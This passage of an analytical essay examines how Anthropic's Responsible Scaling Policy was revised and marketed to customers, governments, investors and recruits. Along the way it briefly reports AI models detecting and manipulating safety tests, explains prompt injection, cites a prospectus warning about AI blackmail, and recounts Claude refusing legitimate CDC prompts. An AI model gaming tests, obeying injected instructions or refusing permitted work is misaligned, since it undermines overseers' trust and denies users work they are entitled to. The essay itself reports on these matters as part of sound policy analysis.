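Anthropic has since added a caveat of the kind Collman and colleagues wanted. When it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it said it could not guarantee its safeguards against sabotage by AI systems, because the systems might increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The rewrite also changed what Anthropic called a commitment.

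| Version | How Anthropic described the policy | What it called a commitment | What it called something weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "a public commitment to a concrete framework" | Pausing scaling or delaying release if safeguards fell behind | Its guesses about level 4 and above |
| October 2024 and May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards | That restriction | |
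| February 2026 | "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" | Governance measures, and promises that depend on competitors | Roadmap goals, and recommendations for the industry |

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission for the Bletchley summit, Anthropic described its original promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Campos had claimed that the word "responsible" implied acceptable risk. Anthropic made that claim outright in the October 2024 version of its framework, where it wrote that its measures "will keep risks below acceptable levels", and repeated it in the May 2025 version. Yet according to Collman and colleagues, who examined the version published between those two, Anthropic had not stated what level of remaining risk it considered acceptable.

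The February 2026 wording is more accurate but inconsistent. In the introduction, Anthropic says that the roadmap goals are not hard commitments, but the central table lists several of them under "We will", and in a footnote Anthropic describes that column as a summary of "commitments". A customer who receives only the table can't tell that the introduction qualifies it.

The document has kept the name Responsible Scaling Policy throughout these changes. Someone who learned in 2023 that it contained a promise to pause could not tell from the title that the promise had changed.

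### Summits and ceremonies

Governments have given the frameworks an authority that companies could not have given them on their own. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked developers for their policies on "Responsible Capability Scaling". According to the Federation of American Scientists, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI all published documents under that heading. The government had therefore labelled the policies "responsible" before anyone had tested whether the companies would follow them. Amodei also prepared remarks on Anthropic's policy for the summit, and these remarks appear in elifland's online index, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023).

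Three weeks later, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology said the summit looked increasingly like "safety washing". In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he objected to world leaders giving it legitimacy. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had interviewed Elon Musk on stage, while groups already harmed by AI systems were not on the guest list.

Dobbe's deeper objection was to the idea of a safe frontier model, which he called an oxymoron. He argued that software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex that nobody understands it well enough to vouch for it. He also argued that most harm arises from how people use a model in a particular setting, so testing the model alone would miss it. He feared that companies would repeat tests until they got the result they wanted, as the Peanut Corporation of America did with salmonella tests before its products killed nine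 people.

Much of this, like Khlaaf's complaint about present harms, concerns which risks matter, not whether a company misrepresented its framework. Dobbe's point about legitimacy is separate and stronger. When a government invites companies to present their safety policies at a summit, it can appear to have approved those policies, even if no official has checked them. Dobbe did not show that the public took the invitation as approval.

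On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation. The ceremony may have increased that risk, because more people will recognise a breach of a promise made at the White House. It may also have reassured people who assume that an agreement signed by a president has legal force. If Larch's developer had signed, it could truthfully tell a hospital so, and the hospital might then ask fewer questions about the developer's safety framework.

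Campos and Dobbe both argued from what names and ceremonies suggest, without asking members of the public what they believed. An experiment could test this by giving three groups the same summary of Larch's framework, including a competitor clause. One group would see the title "Responsible Scaling Policy", another would see "Voluntary Safety Plan", and a third would see the plainer title but also learn that the developer had signed an accord at the White House. Researchers would then ask everyone whether the developer had promised to stop in all circumstances. If the first or third group wrongly said yes more often than the second, the name or the ceremony, respectively, would have misled them. METR's edit of October 2023 is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that some attentive readers worried about what others might believe.

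## Frameworks as selling points to businesses and governments

When a hospital asks whether an AI model is safe, it probably wants to know whether patient records will leak and whether the answers will be right. A safety framework deals with rarer and larger dangers, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies use the word "safety" for both, so a buyer can easily mistake a safety framework for assurance about privacy and accuracy.

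### From questionnaire to contract

Suppose the hospital is considering Larch. The hospital's purchasing department sends the developer a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can read the data and how soon it reports a breach. Other customers ask similar questions, so the developer keeps its certificates and audit reports on a trust portal, a website where buyers can request them. The hospital's lawyers then negotiate a contract with terms including confidentiality, service interruptions and liability.

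Anthropic lists four credentials on its certifications page for business products, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is not among them. Anthropic refers buyers to its trust portal for the documents. The table compares the four credentials with two documents that Anthropic publishes separately. The last column shows whether each one concerns catastrophic risk, judged by a rough test.

| Document | What it mainly covers | Would it have to change if the company dropped a pause commitment? |
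|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An auditor's findings on how the company protects customers' data | No |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company manages information security | No |
| HIPAA-ready configuration | Handling patient data under US health privacy law | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI work | Probably not |
| Usage policy | What customers may do with the model | No |
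| Safety framework | What the company will do about severe risks | Yes |

A salesperson can still send the hospital Larch's framework, and the hospital may find it reassuring. But many commercial contracts include an "entire agreement" clause, under which promises made elsewhere do not count as terms. Unless the contract includes the framework, the hospital may have no contractual claim if Larch breaks or rewrites it.

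### The certificate that sounds most like AI safety

Buyers are most likely to confuse the two kinds of safety when considering ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes it as a set of requirements for running and continually improving an "Artificial Intelligence Management System". A certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and set up procedures for testing and monitoring its systems. The standard does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, so two developers with very different pause commitments could both be certified.

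When Anthropic announced its certificate, it said it hoped the certificate would further assure its partners and the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". It added that the certificate built on existing work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a separate account of its practices, Anthropic lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul as "related commitments" beside the certificate.

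All of this may be true. A purchasing officer who regularly handles such certificates would probably not be misled, but the announcement is also meant for the public. Someone who had never heard of ISO 42001 could reasonably conclude that an independent auditor had checked Anthropic's promises about catastrophic risk. That would be a small, probably unintentional case of safety-washing, and Anthropic could prevent it by stating whether the auditor examined the policy's thresholds and safeguards.

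Protecting customers and protecting outsiders overlap. In an account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic mentions research on resisting prompt injection and other jailbreaking techniques. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a document or web page so that a model obeys them instead of its user, and the model might then send a customer's data to a thief. Customers can use other jailbreaks to get help that endangers outsiders. Research on one problem may help with the other, and good computer security protects both customers' files and the model's weights.

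A developer's safety measures can also conflict with a customer's needs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Refusals help a developer prevent misuse, but they are a fault in the product for a public health agency doing legitimate work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly when they later argued that Anthropic was a security risk.

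### What buyers say about their choices

The survey result that seems to best support the idea that safety sells is two years old. Willison (2024) quotes a report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, on why organisations switch language models. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. The figures are close, and the first combines two concerns, so a bank worried only about leaked account numbers would choose the same answer as one worried about engineered pandemics. The report also says that some companies moved to Anthropic when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the state of the art, which is a performance reason.

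Newer surveys give less support to the idea. Dataiku's *Best LLMs for business* cites a poll of 600 chief information officers, which found that 55% had already switched model providers at least once, mainly to reduce costs, and that 81% expected to rely on two or more in 2026. Dataiku has an interest in these numbers, since it helps companies that use several models at once.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models to open ones because proprietary models improved faster and because the companies had few AI specialists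 of their own and worried about data security. These are reasons to avoid open models, not to pick Anthropic over OpenAI. About 56% of the companies' spending on models went to OpenAI, and the executives expected Anthropic and Google to get 18% each in 2026.

Trust in the leading AI companies had also grown significantly over two years. Safety frameworks may have contributed, but so may buyers' experience of using the products in that time without a disaster. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask buyers whether they had read a framework and whether they would pay more for a stricter one.

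### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Governments buy AI models too. The best-documented case of a safety stance affecting a sale is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Before the dispute, Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout their work together, Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

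That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

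Two days later Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused publicly. He argued that AI could assemble scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law had not caught up. He also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. DW reports that the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the two sides mainly disagreed in practice about who should decide on such uses.

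On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The district court in California suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the record contained little support for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after the Pentagon installed it. The court also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor, so the ruling does not protect a company from losing a sale.

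The other court, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority's concern was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to stop contractors from using it in military work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

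The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

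### What the refusal is evidence of

The two restrictions came from Anthropic's usage policy, a contract with customers about what they may do, not from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute involved no capability threshold, and the usage policy for the Pentagon even allowed offensive cyber operations.

The distinction between the two documents matters because in February Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use, despite Hegseth's threats, but dropped the unconditional pause commitment from its safety framework. A hospital manager who followed the Pentagon story might conclude that Anthropic keeps its safety promises whatever the consequences, and might assume the same of the framework, which had just become less strict.

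The refusal is still good evidence against the view that Anthropic's safety stances are only marketing. The company knew what Hegseth was threatening before it refused. In court it estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Amodei writes that the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

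These figures come from Anthropic, which was suing and so had a reason to make its losses look large. Most of the feared loss came from the punishment rather than the agreement itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic may have expected a court to block the wider measures, as one soon did. A public refusal can also attract customers who share the company's objections. The court record describes only frightened customers, but a company suing over its losses has little reason to mention any gains.

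The Pentagon accused Anthropic of acting for show. Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling", and an internal memo by his under secretary, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations. Even if this was true, it was not safety-washing. Anthropic said it would not permit two uses of its model and it did not permit them, so its claim misled no one.

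Amodei made a similar accusation against OpenAI, which had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal message that a news site later claimed to have published, he called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's customer. Supporting the charge would require comparing what OpenAI told the public about the safety layer with what the layer prevents.

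### Whether demand rewards preventing catastrophes

Even a well-informed customer has little financial reason to pay for catastrophe prevention. A hospital that buys Larch faces lawsuits if Larch leaks patient records. But if Larch helps a stranger start an epidemic, most of the victims will have no connection with the hospital, and refusing to buy Larch would not have protected the hospital from the epidemic.

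Suppose, for illustration, that strong safeguards would add $20,000 a year to the price for each of Larch's 1,000 customers, $20 million in all, and would prevent an average of $500 million a year in harm around the world. The safeguards are clearly worth having, but if the hospital's own share of that harm is $5,000, it loses $15,000 by paying for them. The 1,000 customers would lose money even if they acted together, because their combined share is only $5 million and most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

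A strict framework can make a product less attractive. A hospital planning its work around next year's model will see a commitment to pause partly as a risk that the model will arrive late. The hospital may still like to see a framework on the developer's website, taking it as a sign that the company is careful and probably protects data too. The developer would then have a commercial reason to publish and advertise a framework, but hardly any reason to make it strict.

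A government has better reasons than a business to pay for safety, because it is responsible for the people who would be harmed. The Pentagon dispute concerned permitted uses, so it did not test whether a government would pay for safety, but it does suggest that buyers place a high value on a very capable model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic. In April, weeks after the President had told agencies to stop using the company's products, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on its new Mythos model. News reports cited by the district court said that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it.

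Government buyers can also discourage safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* takes the opposing side, arguing that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. This is a serious argument about the military's use of a model it has bought, but it applies much less to a developer's decision to delay a model it considers too dangerous to sell to anyone.

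A government that wanted safer models could use its contracts to require a supplier to test for listed dangers before each release, give 90 days' notice before loosening its framework, and accept a reduced payment if it breaks either rule. Loosening the framework without notice would then lose the supplier money as well as damage its reputation, and a rival that skipped the tests could not win the contract by offering a lower price.

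## Frameworks in the appeal to investors and recruits

A hospital that loses confidence in Larch's developer can buy another model when its contract ends, but investors and employees usually have more at stake because they put their savings or several years of their careers into the company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to describe itself to investors in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. US law lets investors sue if a prospectus misleads them about something important, so the company had reason to word its statements about safety more carefully than in a blog post.

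### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a letter in it from the founders, who call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses in the prospectus of the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.

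The company also presented safety as good business. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic said it believed that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Reuters). But in the same draft, Anthropic described the return on its safety spending as unclear. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said safety had to share limited funds with computing power and expensive staff.

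These statements are compatible, because a company can expect a reward without knowing its size. But the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research, so investors could not compare the spending with the reputation. The closest figure Wang and Soni give, from a separate announcement in September, is that safety accounted for roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing during one week in July. That week may not be typical, and the figure excludes salaries.

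A company that promotes its reputation for safety also has to warn investors that it could lose that reputation. Anthropic warned that this might happen if its models improved too fast for it to build adequate safeguards, or if an accident at another developer caused "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", much as the Bhopal leak hurt the chemical industry. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled.

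Other passages leave Anthropic free to decide case by case. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. It also could not "assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". An investor who has read this will find it hard to argue later that Anthropic promised to stop at a particular threshold. The wording is consistent with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend without notice.

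### Why 93 pages of warnings prove little

The warnings, legally called risk factors, attracted more attention than anything else about safety in the prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the public version at 335 pages, so the warnings took up about 28% of it. Reuters counted roughly 80 pages of them in the September draft's 261-page main body, or about 31%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only the main body.

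SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus, or 14%, for risk factors. Anthropic's share was about twice that, but a longer list can reflect a riskier business or more cautious lawyers rather than greater candor. SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, so its page count doesn't show how much it told investors about xAI's models. OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare because it does not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

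Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Suppose Larch's developer is about to sell shares, and its lawyers propose a paragraph warning that terrorists might use Larch to build a biological weapon. The paragraph would cost the developer $1 million by putting off a few buyers. Leaving it out would cost $1 billion if such an attack happened and investors won damages because nobody had warned them. The warning is worth including whenever the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand, so a reader of the paragraph can't tell whether the developer's scientists think the chance is one in 500 or one in five.

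The style was predictable enough that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied it in September, before the prospectus was public. In its mock risk factors, a company could not guarantee that its products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

The State of AI, a newsletter, takes the warnings more seriously. It argues that talk of extinction had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had even helped it stand out from its rivals, whereas risk factors are legal statements about what management believes could go wrong. Legal liability does make a prospectus more credible than an essay, but mainly when the prospectus is reassuring, because investors sue over dangers that a company hid and seldom over dangers that it exaggerated. An alarming statement in a prospectus may therefore be no better evidence than the same statement on a website.

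Some of Anthropic's warnings are more informative because they include facts specific to the company. Nolan quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. An investor can ask how large the share is and whether humans check the work, whereas a general statement that AI might be dangerous offers no similar details to ask about.

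### The prospectus beside the policy

Anthropic had already made many of the same claims in its Responsible Scaling Policy or when it launched the policy in 2023. It said then that the policy dealt with risks in which a model "directly causes large scale devastation", through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions. The table compares four claims. The prospectus wording on testing and new releases comes from the September draft.

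| Subject | In the policy or at its launch | In the prospectus | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Models could cause large-scale devastation (2023) | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Agree |
| Tests | AI systems may increasingly "detect and manipulate testing" (February 2026) | Models' awareness of tests is "a significant limitation" on judging their safety | Agree |
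| Safeguards | The company's measures "will keep risks below acceptable levels" (2024 and 2025) | No guarantee that the safeguards will be adequate | Conflict with the old policy |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors (July 2026) | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" | Different emphasis |

The conflict over safeguards is less serious than it looks, because Anthropic dropped the confident wording from its policy in February, eight months before the prospectus. The current policy and the prospectus contain similar doubts, but someone who remembered only the 2025 version would have had a more reassuring picture than the company was willing to give investors.

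The last row matters more. Its two statements are compatible, since a company can release models continually and still delay a dangerous one, but they give a reader very different ideas of what Anthropic normally does. The policy describes when Anthropic would hold back a model, and the draft explains that the company's revenue depends on new ones. Both are relevant to an investor, who needs to know that a model might hurt people and that the company might forgo sales to prevent it.

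In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company to investors, and that it was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* fits that complaint, as it says that concerns about catastrophe have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", among others. This is much less alarming than Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity.

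Nolan, by contrast, calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. She was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own leaders say elsewhere, so both can be right. Mowshowitz's inference about motive is less certain, because lawyers write cautiously for every client and a flat tone may show only that they edited the text. His claim that the company will not slow down alone has better support. He reads the prospectus as saying that the whole industry would have to pace AI development together, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. Anthropic's policy likewise does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

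One of the quoted warnings could mislead more subtly. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". This suggests that responsible development would remove the danger, which is the assumption Campos objected to in the name "responsible scaling". Anthropic did add that there was "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", so an investor who read both sentences would not have been misled, though many people who bought the shares will have read neither.

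### What investors paid for

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount on record for a stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

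Warnings of extinction did not deter investors, but that doesn't show that they paid extra for safety. Their estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen after financial news, first from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and again when technology shares dropped on 5 November. The shares still sold for more than the top of the price range, even though Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, the day it set the range, that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research, and the Center for AI Safety published its attack on the company on the day of the sale.

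Some buyers probably gave little thought to Anthropic's policies. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), an analyst suggests that part of the demand came from investors who did not want to miss a rare chance to invest in a leading AI company. It also cites an estimate that index-tracking funds, which buy shares automatically to match the market, would account for up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

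*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing shows that the new policy was compatible with a very large investment, but not that investors wanted the commitment gone. They may have agreed terms before they knew about the change, and Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as the reason for it.

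In theory, investors have a stronger reason than customers to want catastrophes prevented, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company they own. But they can lose only what they invested, whether Claude causes $2 trillion of damage or $200 trillion. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, in which case the victims would bear most of the remaining cost. Index funds have more to lose, since they also own shares in the rest of the economy, but they do not choose companies by reading safety frameworks.

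Ordinary shareholders could do little to change the framework. The founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This arrangement protects a strict framework from shareholders who want faster growth, but also a lax one from shareholders who want more caution, so its value for safety depends on who holds the votes.

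David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. The money could also pay for a pause. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* puts Anthropic's share of the public sale at about $79.4 billion. The total is about $211 billion, three times the $69.8 billion the company must pay for computing and other commitments within twelve months.

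At the listing, Amodei said that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". On these figures, delaying one model by a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic. A long halt would be harder to afford, because its purchases and leases come to about $895 billion and it has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not customers use its models. Because Anthropic has this much cash and its founders can outvote everyone else, it would find it difficult to blame its shareholders if it abandoned a promise to delay a model briefly.

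### Recruits who came for safety

In the prospectus, the founders also present their commitment to the mission as a competitive advantage that helps them attract talented people, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney. Anthropic lists as a risk that competition, departures or rapid growth could pull it away from the mission and damage its culture. As with the other risk factors, its lawyers had reason to include this whether or not it was likely, but it is consistent with Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

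Jacob Coxon, the researcher who spoke of "gambling with our lives", joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. According to The State of AI, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

Coxon's complaint was that competition wears down sincere commitments that don't bind the company, not that Anthropic faked its concern. Whether the company had misled him depends on what he believed when he accepted the job. If he joined after 24 February thinking that Anthropic would stop alone when its safeguards fell behind, he relied on a reputation based on a promise the company had already dropped. If he knew about the change and hoped that the staff would hold the company back anyway, he was disappointed, but the company hadn't misled him. His resignation is also only one person's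 experience at a company that had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

In his post on the details of the February rewrite, Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee might have turned down another job or moved to another city because of those promises, and could not undo that decision the way a customer can by switching suppliers.

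Recruits often learn about a company from outside sources. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, has continued to recommend Anthropic to talented engineers. Critics in the effective altruism movement, where many people in AI safety come from, object that the company has shifted from cautious research towards selling models to businesses and the military. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the movement's online forum, reports the harsher charge that Anthropic's real mission is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons.

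The case for recommending these jobs is that if everyone who worried about catastrophe refused to work at Anthropic, the company would hire people who worried less to run the tests and advise on releases. Critics reply that a skilled engineer also helps the company build more powerful models, whatever the engineer's own views. Which effect is larger depends on the job. A biologist who tests whether models help with weapons adds little to Anthropic's ability to build more powerful models quickly, whereas an engineer who makes training faster adds a lot.

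An adviser can recommend the biologist's job without endorsing the company's framework, but a reader may take the listing as an endorsement of both. Anthropic would share the blame for that mistake only if it encouraged it, for example by citing the recommendation to candidates. The adviser could prevent the mistake by stating beside the listing that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

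### Whether recruits make a promise harder to abandon

Employees who joined a company because of its commitment to safety can make it expensive to weaken its framework, even if the framework's own rules make it easy. In the imaginary case of Larch, the developer faced a delay costing $60 million and could avoid it by rewriting its promise, at a cost of $20 million. Suppose 200 employees had joined because of that promise and 20 of them would resign if the developer rewrote it, each costing $3 million in recruitment and lost work. Rewriting the promise would then cost $80 million, so the developer would accept the delay.

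Share ownership can weaken this effect. Technology companies usually give employees shares in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. If large forfeits persuaded 15 of the 20 to stay, rewriting would cost only $35 million and the company would drop the promise. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. That gives employees who are still due shares a strong reason to stay, but it also gives others enough money to leave. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, though most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

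The effect may also wear off. When a company weakens a promise, the people who care most about it are likely to resign first, and a company that has become rich and famous can replace them with people who came for the pay. The next change will then meet less resistance. An employee who wants to protect the framework may do better to stay and object, especially if the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns.

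Anthropic went ahead with the February rewrite, which suggests that it could tolerate the effects of disappointing staff. Measuring those effects would require figures on how many people resigned or turned down offers in the months before and after, ideally separating those who had given safety as their reason for joining. Even those figures could understate the disappointment, because the company's valuation rose from $380 billion to about $1.5 trillion between February and November, which would have kept many people there whatever they thought of the policy.

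Anthropic's employees have considerable bargaining power. According to Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, the company had more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Most of that revenue would continue if one employee resigned, but a group of specialists leaving together could delay a model.

Some employees also have formal votes on certain matters. The company issues them special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and these employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff who joined for safety could refuse to support an attempt to weaken the trust, or they could vote with the founders to override it.

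## How commitments are revised and who notices

Employees who want to resist a weaker framework first have to notice that it has become weaker. So do customers, investors and journalists, most of whom will never compare two versions of a policy line by line. Their chances of noticing depend on the kind of change and how the company announces it.

### Kinds of change and kinds of notice

A correction fixes a rule that failed to serve its purpose, such as Anthropic's three-month testing deadline, which had led to rushed tests. A clarification explains a duty more clearly without changing it. A weakening lets the company do less than before in at least some situations. A replacement swaps one way of controlling risk for another, so readers can't match the old and new versions clause by clause. Companies also strengthen their frameworks, but have no reason to hide that.

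Readers can often tell a clarification from a weakening by applying both versions of a commitment to the same model. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until its classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests, and then changes "99%" to "nearly all", calling this a clarification. If the classifiers block 95%, the old text requires a delay and the new text arguably doesn't. The change is a weakening, though the developer may still have a good reason for it.

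A company can announce a change, record it only in a changelog (a list of revisions kept with the document), or not record it at all. A changelog entry can also be misleading, for example by describing the removal of a promise as a clarification. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version since the first. One October 2024 entry begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models" and then records that Anthropic removed a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a copy. Anthropic reasoned that those models were not yet dangerous enough to need the protection, which may be right.

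The October 2024 revision also contained a change that the changelog does not list. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of the policy's escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection. That is a much more ordinary event in a competitive industry, and it meant that a careless rival could release Anthropic from its promise to pause. Anthropic introduced the changelog entry as a list of the "most notable changes", so it didn't claim to be complete.

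### What changed before Claude Opus 4

The table sets the wording of four commitments side by side.

| Commitment | Earlier wording | Later wording | How Anthropic recorded the change |
|---|---|---|---|
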